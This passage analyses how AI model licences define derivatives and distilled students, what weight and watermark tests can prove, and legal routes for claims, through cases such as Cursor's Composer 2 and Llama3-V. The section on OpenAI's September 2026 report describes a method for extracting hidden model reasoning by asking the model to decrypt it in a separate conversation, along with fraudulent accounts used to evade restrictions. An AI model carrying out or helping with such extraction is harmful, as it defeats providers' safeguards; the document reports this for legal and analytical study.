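An owner can define what counts as derivation in the model's licence before any dispute starts. Some licences cover students as well as copies, while others have no rule about training on outputs. These definitions rarely match what tests can detect. A licence may cover a relationship that nobody can prove from the models themselves, or permit one that a weight test can prove with near certainty.

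### Licences that count students

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. Under these terms, "Model Derivatives" include modified copies of Gemma and works based on it. They also include any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition lists training on synthetic data generated by Gemma as one such method.

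A developer who distributes such a student must pass on Google's use restrictions and a copy of the terms. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the developer must delete Gemma and every Model Derivative. That would include a student trained from random weights, even though it contains none of Gemma's.

The OpenRAIL licences, which let people reuse a model but forbid certain uses, can be just as broad. *CodeML OpenRAIL-M v0.1* (2022), from BigCode, a research project on code-generating models, covers derivatives. These include any model "created or initialized by transfer of patterns" from the licensed model's weights, activations or output, again if the aim is similar performance. The derivative's developer may choose another licence for it but must keep the original use restrictions.

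Both definitions depend on the developer's purpose. Suppose one developer trains a model on 5,000 Gemma answers to imitate Gemma, and another uses the same answers only to teach a model to lay out tables. The first model is a derivative under Google's terms and the second probably isn't, but a test would detect the same influence in both.

The ModelGo draft that Duan shared in April 2026 separates copies from students, which Duan's December 2025 version had put in one category. The separation suits a tester better because each kind needs its own evidence. "Derivative Materials" are modifications of the licensed model and expressly exclude anything trained on its outputs. "Extracted Models" are those that a developer trains on the outputs to get similar behaviour. Anyone who distributes either kind must use the same licence and supply the model in a form that others can adapt. An Extracted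 Model also needs a notice that it came from the licensed model's output.

### Llama's rule on outputs

Meta's Llama licences cover distilled students without calling them derivative works. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who distributes the model or a derivative work must include the licence and display "Built with Llama". Separately, anyone who uses Llama, or "any outputs or results" from it, to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" must begin that model's name with "Llama" if they distribute it. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same naming rule.

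Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a model trained on synthetic data from Llama 3.1. That model may contain nothing of Llama, so it doesn't need the "Built with Llama" label, but its name must still include "Llama". Meta (2023) barred Llama 2's users from using its outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Meta kept a ban for Llama 3 and dropped it with Llama 3.1, but the older models are still under their original licences.

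The naming rule applies regardless of how much Llama material a developer uses or why. A developer who has Llama grade another model's answers during training arguably uses Llama's "results" to improve that model, even if the model never trains on text Llama generated. The licensed materials also include Meta's model code and training code. Someone who uses that code to train a model from new random weights may therefore have to put "Llama" in the model's name, even though an ownership test should not flag the model.

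DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is an example of a model with two parents. DeepSeek owned the training text, but the starting weights came from Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's rule, read literally, requires the model's name to start with "Llama", so the name DeepSeek chose would breach it unless Meta had agreed to that name.

### Permissive licences and the newest releases

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences were written for software, long before today's language models. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the licensed material if they keep its notices in "all copies or substantial portions". Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Neither licence mentions training on a model's outputs, and Duan argues that this omission leaves activities such as distillation beyond the model owner's control.

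In May 2026, the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for models. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, a single file grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights, and users don't have to publish their modifications. The licence puts no conditions on outputs. Its most controversial clause ends the rights of anyone who sues claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright.

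Most of the main open model families have moved towards permissive terms:

- **Gemma:** Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. A student of Gemma 3 can be a Model Derivative, while a student of Gemma 4 carries no such condition.
- **Llama:** Llama 4 has Meta's own licence. Meta's newer open model, Muse Glimmer, has Apache 2.0, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. Meta made it by distilling its larger Muse model.
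- **Qwen:** State of AI lists Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 under Apache 2.0. BestHub reports that Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API, without releasing the weights.
- **DeepSeek:** V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has the MIT licence.
- **Kimi:** Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a new licence of its own.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page covers the model and its "derivative works", but doesn't define that term. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K3". The licence has no rule about training other models on K3's outputs. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

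Companies that keep their weights private rely on terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, bar customers from using outputs to develop competing models. These terms restrict what a customer does, so they don't have to define when one model derives from another. A customer who trains a student model that competes with its teacher would breach them, but might not if the student were trained on the same answers for an unrelated task.

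### What a test could show under each licence

The table compares the clauses for five relationships. The last two rows give the kind of test that could reveal each relationship and what someone would still need to find out before alleging a breach.

| Terms | Fine-tune | Merge | Student | Second-hand outputs | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before version 4, and OpenRAIL | Covered | Covered | Covered if meant to perform similarly | Covered on paper for the same purpose | Not covered |
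| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Label and name | Label and name | Name only | Name only, if the developer accepted the licence | Name, if the developer used Meta's code |
| ModelGo draft, 2026 | Same licence | Same licence | Same licence and a notice | The same, if the developer accepted the licence | Arguable: "Model" includes the architecture |
| Kimi K3 | Covered, with duties for large businesses | Covered, with the same duties | No rule | No rule | Covered only for reused code |
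| MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW | Keep notices | Keep notices | No rule | No rule | Keep notices for reused code |
| API terms against competing models | Customers don't have the weights | Customers don't have the weights | Barred if it competes | Usually no agreement with the developer | No rule if the developer used no outputs |
| **Useful test** | Weight test | Weight test that recovers the proportions | Comparison with an earlier version of the student, or a watermark test | Watermark test | None |
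| **Still to establish** | Missing notice, label or name | The same, for every parent | Purpose, and which terms the developer accepted | Who collected the outputs, and under what terms | Whether the developer reused code |

Several licences can apply to a merged model. Meta lets people own the changes they make to Llama, so someone who merges two Llama fine-tunes may need permission from both fine-tuners as well as from Meta. Licences also differ in how much of the original model a merge must contain for them to apply. Meta's definition of its materials includes "any portion thereof", which would cover a merge containing a tenth of a Llama model. The MIT licence requires its notice to be included in "substantial portions" of the original but doesn't define "substantial".

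Rules about outputs are much harder to enforce with a test. Even if a student of an older Gemma model clearly learned from Gemma's text, the test can't show that its developer wanted it to perform like Gemma. Meta's naming rule doesn't depend on intent, but it applies even when outputs are a tiny share of the student's training data, and a test that has only the student's answers will probably miss such a small share.

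Owners of open models also have trouble using watermarks. The common kind depends on the software that picks each token, and anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Meta says it can't see the outputs of downloaded Llama models unless someone publishes or shares them, so it has no record of them to compare with a suspect's training data.

An ownership test may need to identify a model's version as well as its family. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids developers to train unrelated models on Llama 3's outputs, while the Llama 3.1 licence allows this with Llama 3.1's outputs if the developer follows a naming rule. If the two versions' outputs are too similar to tell apart, a test that traces a student to "Llama" cannot establish whether its developer broke the licence.

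When a model has a permissive licence, a positive test result often reflects use that the owner allowed. Qwen3 is under Apache 2.0, so if a weight test traces a suspect model to Qwen3, the suspect's developer was free to use those weights. The owner can complain only if the developer left out the notices that the licence requires, and checking for them requires reading the files that came with the suspect model.

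### Who has to follow the terms

A developer accepts Meta's licence by clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part of Llama. Acceptance matters more for models than for ordinary software. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that weights are basically data, with nothing in them for copyright to protect. If he is right, an owner would have to rely on the licence as a contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it.

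Anyone who downloads Llama, generates answers and trains a student on them has accepted the terms, but a person who finds those answers in a public dataset may never have seen the licence. The terms don't follow the answers, because the duty to pass on the terms applies to models. Google states that outputs are not Model Derivatives and claims no rights in them, and the ModelGo draft sets no conditions on distributing outputs. A licensee can thus publish a large set of answers with no terms attached. Duan notes that many datasets on Hugging Face don't name the model that generated them.

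As written, Google's terms go further, because they treat using a Model Derivative as acceptance, just like using Gemma itself. If someone who had never seen the terms trained a model to imitate Gemma using a public dataset of its answers, the result could be a Model Derivative, and running it would then count as accepting the terms. Google would probably struggle to enforce this, because courts usually want evidence that a person had notice of the terms.

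An API customer accepts the provider's terms of service, but a third party who buys the answers from that customer normally doesn't. The same weights can also come with different terms. DeepSeek offers V4 Pro under the MIT licence, while NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists Nvidia's own model agreement and trial terms for the copy Nvidia hosts. Even if a test identifies the weights, it can't show which agreement the developer accepted.

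### Can an open-source licence cover students?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of criteria for open-source licences. In December 2025 Josh Berkus, an OSI board member, asked whether a licence could meet these criteria while placing conditions on distilled models. The ModelGo draft then under review allowed distillation but counted distilled models as derivatives. It was a copyleft licence, so anyone who distributed a derivative had to use the same licence.

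The discussion centred on the sixth criterion, which forbids discrimination against any field of work, and the ninth, which forbids restrictions on other software distributed alongside the licensed software. One participant in the OSI forum thread *Distillation and OSS Licensing* defended the clause as an ordinary contract. Users who download the model agree that if they distil it and distribute the student, they will use the same licence. This duty would not depend on copyright in the outputs or stop anyone from distilling the model.

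Another participant compared it to a graphics program whose licence set conditions on every picture made with it, and said nobody would accept that program as open source. The defender replied that the clause would leave ordinary outputs alone and cover only new models that depend statistically on the original. A later contributor thought the sixth criterion was probably not a problem but was less sure about the ninth, because a student learns the original's behaviour without copying it directly.

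In *ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*, the lawyer Pamela Chestek (2025) made the more practical objection that putting conditions on a model's output isn't workable. The defender in the forum also conceded that the clause wouldn't reach people who only used an API or scraped published outputs, and that proving distillation would be expensive.

Duan worried that a share-alike licence might not work as people expected if it left out distillation, because a developer could train a student on the model's outputs and release it under any terms. Duan also feared that large-scale distillation would discourage companies from releasing open models and push them towards service agreements that forbid it. But on December 15, Duan withdrew the licence, saying that it probably didn't meet the Open Source Definition and that nobody could reliably verify distillation. The revised draft of April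 2026 came with an admission that it still didn't meet the definition.

The ninth criterion doesn't settle the matter, because developers usually distribute a student separately from its teacher. The difficulty of enforcement is a better objection, although Duan stated it a little too strongly. Rawat and colleagues' method can identify a student's teacher, but it can also name the wrong one when the true teacher isn't among the candidates. A licence that relied on such a test would therefore put innocent developers at risk. If it relied on developers' own disclosures instead, it would mostly bind those who are honest.

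### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched its Composer 2 model on March 19, 2026, without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy server, which can record what an application sends, and found a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The identifier pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it quickly blocked it for Composer 2 too.

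Kimi K2.5 came with the MIT licence plus one extra condition. Any commercial product that used the model or "any derivative works" and had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name prominently in its interface. A user quoted this condition on Cursor's forum, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it. Natural 20, a newsletter, gave Cursor's reported revenue as $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold.

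Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving the Kimi base out of the announcement was a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes continued training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

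Moonshot's response changed within a day or so. According to BestHub's timeline, Yulun Du, a Moonshot researcher, publicly challenged Cursor on March 20. Moonshot then said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

By Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much computation for further training as Moonshot had used to train the base model. Composer 2 would therefore fail Nikolić and colleagues' test, which requires customisation to take little computation, even though Composer 2's training clearly began from Kimi's weights. The display condition applied to derivative works however much work went into them, so the amount of further training didn't by itself remove Cursor's duty.

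Whether Cursor broke the licence is less clear. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first. But Moonshot could have agreed different terms with Fireworks, and it didn't say in its public statement whether the display condition still applied. Moonshot's newer K3 licence explicitly exempts anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner". With such an exemption, Cursor could have built the same model from the same weights without having to display Kimi's name.

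## What does a positive test prove about theft?

An ownership test can show that one model came from another. To prove theft, the owner must also show how the developer got the source model or its outputs, and that the developer had no right to use them that way. For example, Cursor acknowledged that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but whether it broke the licence depends on what Moonshot had agreed with Fireworks, which comparing the two models' weights could never reveal.

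### Five histories behind one result

Even a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ on a weight test doesn't show how two models came to be related. The suspect's developer may have downloaded public weights and either followed or ignored the licence. The developer may also have obtained private weights through a leak or a break-in, or both models may descend from a third. If the tester compared answers instead of weights, another possibility is that the developer only trained on outputs collected through the source model's API.

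The test doesn't help anyone choose between explanations that predict the same result. By Bayes' rule,

odds of theft after the test = odds before the test × P(positive if stolen) / P(positive if permitted)

Suppose that, before the test, permitted use seems nine times as likely as a break-in. A copy tests positive about 99 per cent of the time however the developer got it, so a positive result is equally likely under both explanations, and permitted use is still nine times as likely afterwards. A smaller p-value wouldn't change this, because it would only be stronger evidence that the models aren't independent, which is true under both explanations.

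Other evidence has to separate the five histories.

| History | Evidence that would single it out | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use of open weights | Weights that were public before the suspect's training began, with the required notices in the suspect's files | Whether the developer met every condition |
| Use in breach of a licence | The licence version the developer accepted, and a missing notice, name or payment | Whether a private agreement set other terms |
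| Leak or intrusion | Logs of access to the stored weights, a match with a version the owner never released, or a mark unique to one recipient's copy | Who took the copy, and whether the suspect's developer knew |
| Distillation through an API | Account, payment and network records, and the same answers in the developer's training files | Whether the account holder trained the model or sold the answers |
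| Shared ancestor | An equally good match with an earlier public model, and no trace of the source's own later changes | Whether the developer also used the source |

Dates can easily rule out some explanations for a positive test. If the suspect model's early checkpoints matched the source model before the source's owner published it, the developer can't have downloaded the public release. That leaves a leak, a shared ancestor or copying in the other direction.

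An owner who gives private weights to several partners can put a different watermark in each copy. The watermark in a leaked copy then shows which partner received that copy, although an employee or an intruder may have taken it.

In principle, an owner could mark API answers in a similar way. For each prompt from a suspicious account, the owner generates two equally good answers, sends one chosen by coin toss and keeps the other private. If the suspect model never trained on that account's answers, it should assign the sent answer the higher probability about half the time. With 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation of that share is 0.5 percentage points, so a share of 52 per cent would be four standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.00003. Such a result would link the model to the account's answers, but not necessarily to the account holder. To run the test, the owner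 would need the suspect model's weights or an API that reveals its token probabilities.

### How people identified Llama3-V as a copy

On May 29, 2024, a team that included two Stanford students claimed it could train a model to rival GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images, for $500. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), social media users soon noticed that the team's model, Llama3-V, closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model that the Chinese company ModelBest had developed with Tsinghua University.

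The first clues were that Llama3-V had nearly the same structure and code as MiniCPM, with some variables renamed, and that its tokenizer included special symbols the MiniCPM team had just invented. BestHub reports that someone also renamed the variables in MiniCPM's weights file and successfully ran it with Llama3-V's code. This is good evidence of a shared architecture and copied code, but a model rebuilt to the same design could pass that check with completely different weights.

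The weights were more revealing. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. When testers added a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights, the resulting model behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

Independently trained models wouldn't have weights this close, but models built from the same base might. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 was built on Meta's Llama 3, so any other model built on Llama 3 would also share a great deal with it. The accusers therefore needed to find something that MiniCPM had and Llama 3 lacked.

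The evidence came from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, ancient texts from China's Warring States period. The MiniCPM researchers had spent months scanning the slips and labelling each character by hand. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist and ModelBest's chief scientist, said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that the team had never published these data. Yet Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

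A shared Llama 3 base can't explain how the students' model got a skill that came from unpublished data. Distillation could in principle pass on both the skill and the mistakes, but the students would have needed suitable images, and their model's weights would probably not have ended up so close to MiniCPM's. Copying is by far the best explanation for the similar weights and the bamboo-slip results together.

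South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that two of the students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, admitted within days that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. They then apologised for failing to verify that Llama3-V was original and promised to withdraw it. They said the code was written by a third member, Mustafa Aljadery, whom they could not reach. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Laboratory, condemned the copying. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* quotes him describing it as apparently the work of "a few undergrads".

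MiniCPM's weights were public, so nobody had to break into anything to get them. The students' offence was presenting someone else's model as their own. The tests established that the model was a copy, and the students' own announcement showed that they had claimed it as their work.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

By contrast, the American companies that accused Chinese developers in 2026 could see who had been querying their models, but published little or nothing about the models those queries supposedly helped to train.

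In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from industry partners. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers there. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

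If these details are right, they are strong evidence that the three companies collected Claude's answers on purpose. But Anthropic published only a summary of its records, so outsiders can't check the records themselves, and it reported no test of the accused models. The records also can't show how many of the answers the companies used in training.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to Claude's influence. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, but a student model can improve with far fewer answers than DeepSeek collected. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade work rather than write text for a student to imitate. Such grades can steer a model's training without giving it any of Claude's text, so a watermark or style test might not detect Claude's influence.

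Other accusations relied on similar records. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic cited 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million interactions over six weeks.

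In an April memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that China was using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In a July 22 post on X, he accused Moonshot of covertly distilling US models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Some called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and argued that training on a model's outputs isn't intellectual property theft, because nobody holds copyright in them.

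Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, replied on X. Xian pointed out that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's text from the start. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's text in the last stage of training, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on a few thousand answers in much less than two weeks. It also assumes that Moonshot had no access to Fable before July 1.

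In September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also say that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train an earlier model, Kimi K2.

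The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and the skills that each company targeted, but they include no usage logs or tests of the Chinese models. Part of at least one entry is also impossible as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

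China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. These points defend distillation in general, but not the companies' alleged use of false accounts to get around a ban.

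OpenAI made its own accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, which customers normally can't see. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when it stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it gave no technical evidence for this, citing security reasons for withholding more.

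Most of that activity came after K3's release on July 15. Even if Moonshot was responsible, the prompts from late July can't have helped train the version of K3 named in the White House's earlier accusation.

Anthropic therefore made public only summarised usage records, and OpenAI gave counts of suspicious prompts without supporting the attribution. The White House provided neither records nor tests with its July accusation.

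Anthropic and OpenAI could add to this evidence by using Rawat and colleagues' method to measure whether K3 predicts their models' text unusually well compared with an earlier Kimi model. K3's weights are public, and the companies' text includes hidden reasoning that outsiders lack. A positive result would support the claim that K3 learned from Claude or GPT, and the account records would help explain how. Neither would be enough alone, because Moonshot could have collected answers that it never used, or trained on a public dataset that someone else had collected.

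Governments can act without that kind of proof. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The Trump administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies.

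In November, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to certain data centres abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes this as an export rule, so it is not a penalty for distillation, but it could still hurt an accused company. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

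### Copyright and its doubts

US copyright protects original works by human authors. Code that people write to train a model qualifies, but the weights may not, because an algorithm calculates them. An owner can argue that people chose the data, architecture and training settings, though a defendant can reply that nobody chose the individual weights the way a novelist chooses words.

If a court did protect weights by copyright, a positive weight test would be valuable evidence, because copyright forbids copying but allows independent creation, and a positive result rejects the null hypothesis that the models are independent. The claim could cover copies, fine-tunes and perhaps merges that include enough of the source, but not a student that started from its own random weights.

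For distilled students, the owner would need a copyright in the teacher's outputs, which is also doubtful. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, Legal Layer's legal guide for developers, cites Louis Tompros of Harvard Law School, who argues that providers have little recourse because copyright protects human creations. OpenAI's terms also give users the rights to the text they receive, which makes it awkward for OpenAI to sue them for using it.

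Even if outputs were protected, a student's developer could claim fair use, and US courts have disagreed about whether fair use covers AI training. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a judge rejected the defence for a legal search tool that learned from a competitor's material. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, other judges accepted it for generative models. A student that competes with its teacher is a generative model, like those in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but it also learned from a competitor's material, as the tool in *Ross* did.

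### Improper means or reverse engineering?

A trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights on a company's private servers can qualify. However clearly the tests showed copying, a trade secret claim over MiniCPM's weights would have failed because anyone could download them.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which include theft, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. It expressly allows reverse engineering, where someone lawfully obtains a product and works out how it was made. Breaking into a server to take weights is plainly improper, but it is much harder to say whether distillation is.

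Legal Layer argues that distillation can be trade secret misappropriation in two ways. A customer who knowingly breaks a rule against distillation loses the protection for reverse engineering, because that protection assumes the product came without restrictions. A developer who also uses fake accounts or gets around technical limits has acquired the secret improperly. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to take tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the courts treated taking them on that scale as misappropriation.

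*Compulife* isn't a close precedent for distillation, as Legal Layer concedes. The secret in that case was a database, which the competitor rebuilt quote by quote. A student's developer infers how the teacher behaves from its answers, without recovering its weights, and that sounds a lot like reverse engineering. No court has settled whether distillation is trade secret theft.

The argument about fake accounts is more convincing than the one about broken terms, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A promise not to train a competing model doesn't oblige customers to keep the answers secret, and they may be free to publish them. If every breach of a provider's terms turned reverse engineering into theft, companies could use contracts to remove a protection that Congress put in the statute.

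Hidden reasoning is also more likely to qualify as a trade secret than ordinary answers, because OpenAI encrypts it to keep customers from reading it. OpenAI says that in July the operators tricked the model into revealing it. That gives OpenAI a stronger argument than if they had only saved many normal replies.

A positive test would help prove that the developer used the secret, but not how the developer got it. Someone who builds on a model made with an improperly obtained secret is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that another person had obtained it that way. A developer who trains a student on answers found in a public dataset has a good defence, even if a test shows that the student learned from them.

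### Contract claims

A claim for breach of contract avoids most of these questions, because the owner doesn't need a copyright or a trade secret. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a court enforced a licence that restricted the use of data that copyright wouldn't have protected. In *Bowers v. Baystate*, a court upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering. A provider can therefore forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, but to enforce the ban it must show that the accused developer, or someone acting for it, accepted the terms.

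Account records can show that users accepted the provider's terms and how many answers each account received. A positive test would add evidence that someone trained a model on those answers, which the terms prohibit. If the accounts were fraudulent, the provider could allege a breach without a test.

| Legal route | Relationships it could cover | Main difficulty | What a positive test would add |
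|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in weights | Copies, fine-tunes, and merges or borrowed parts if substantial | Weights may have no human author | Strong evidence of copying |
| Copyright in outputs | Students | Doubtful authorship, and possibly fair use | Evidence of training on the outputs |
| Trade secrets | Any model made from stolen private weights, and possibly students | Distillation may be lawful reverse engineering | Evidence that the developer used the secret |
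| Contract | Whatever the terms name | The developer must have accepted them | Evidence of a forbidden use |

None of these routes would give the owner of a published design a claim against someone who only rebuilt it from the paper. Nor does one model's owner have a claim against another's merely because both models derive from the same ancestor, although the ancestor's owner may have a claim against both.

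### The same claims in the European Union

According to Legal Layer, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. Disputes over private weights or API terms would therefore raise similar questions there. The copyright rules differ more. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets people with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, including commercial AI training. Rights holders can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.

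Legal Layer suggests that model owners could use this opt-out against distillation. But the opt-out helps only owners who have rights in the outputs, and the doubts about human authorship arise in Europe too. The EU also has a separate right that protects investment in databases. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that this right covers investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data, so it may not cover text that a model generates.

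Where the owner has such rights, the exception doesn't cover anyone who got access with false credentials. If account records showed that a developer had used fake accounts, the developer would lose the exception's protection, whether or not an ownership test could detect the teacher in the finished model.
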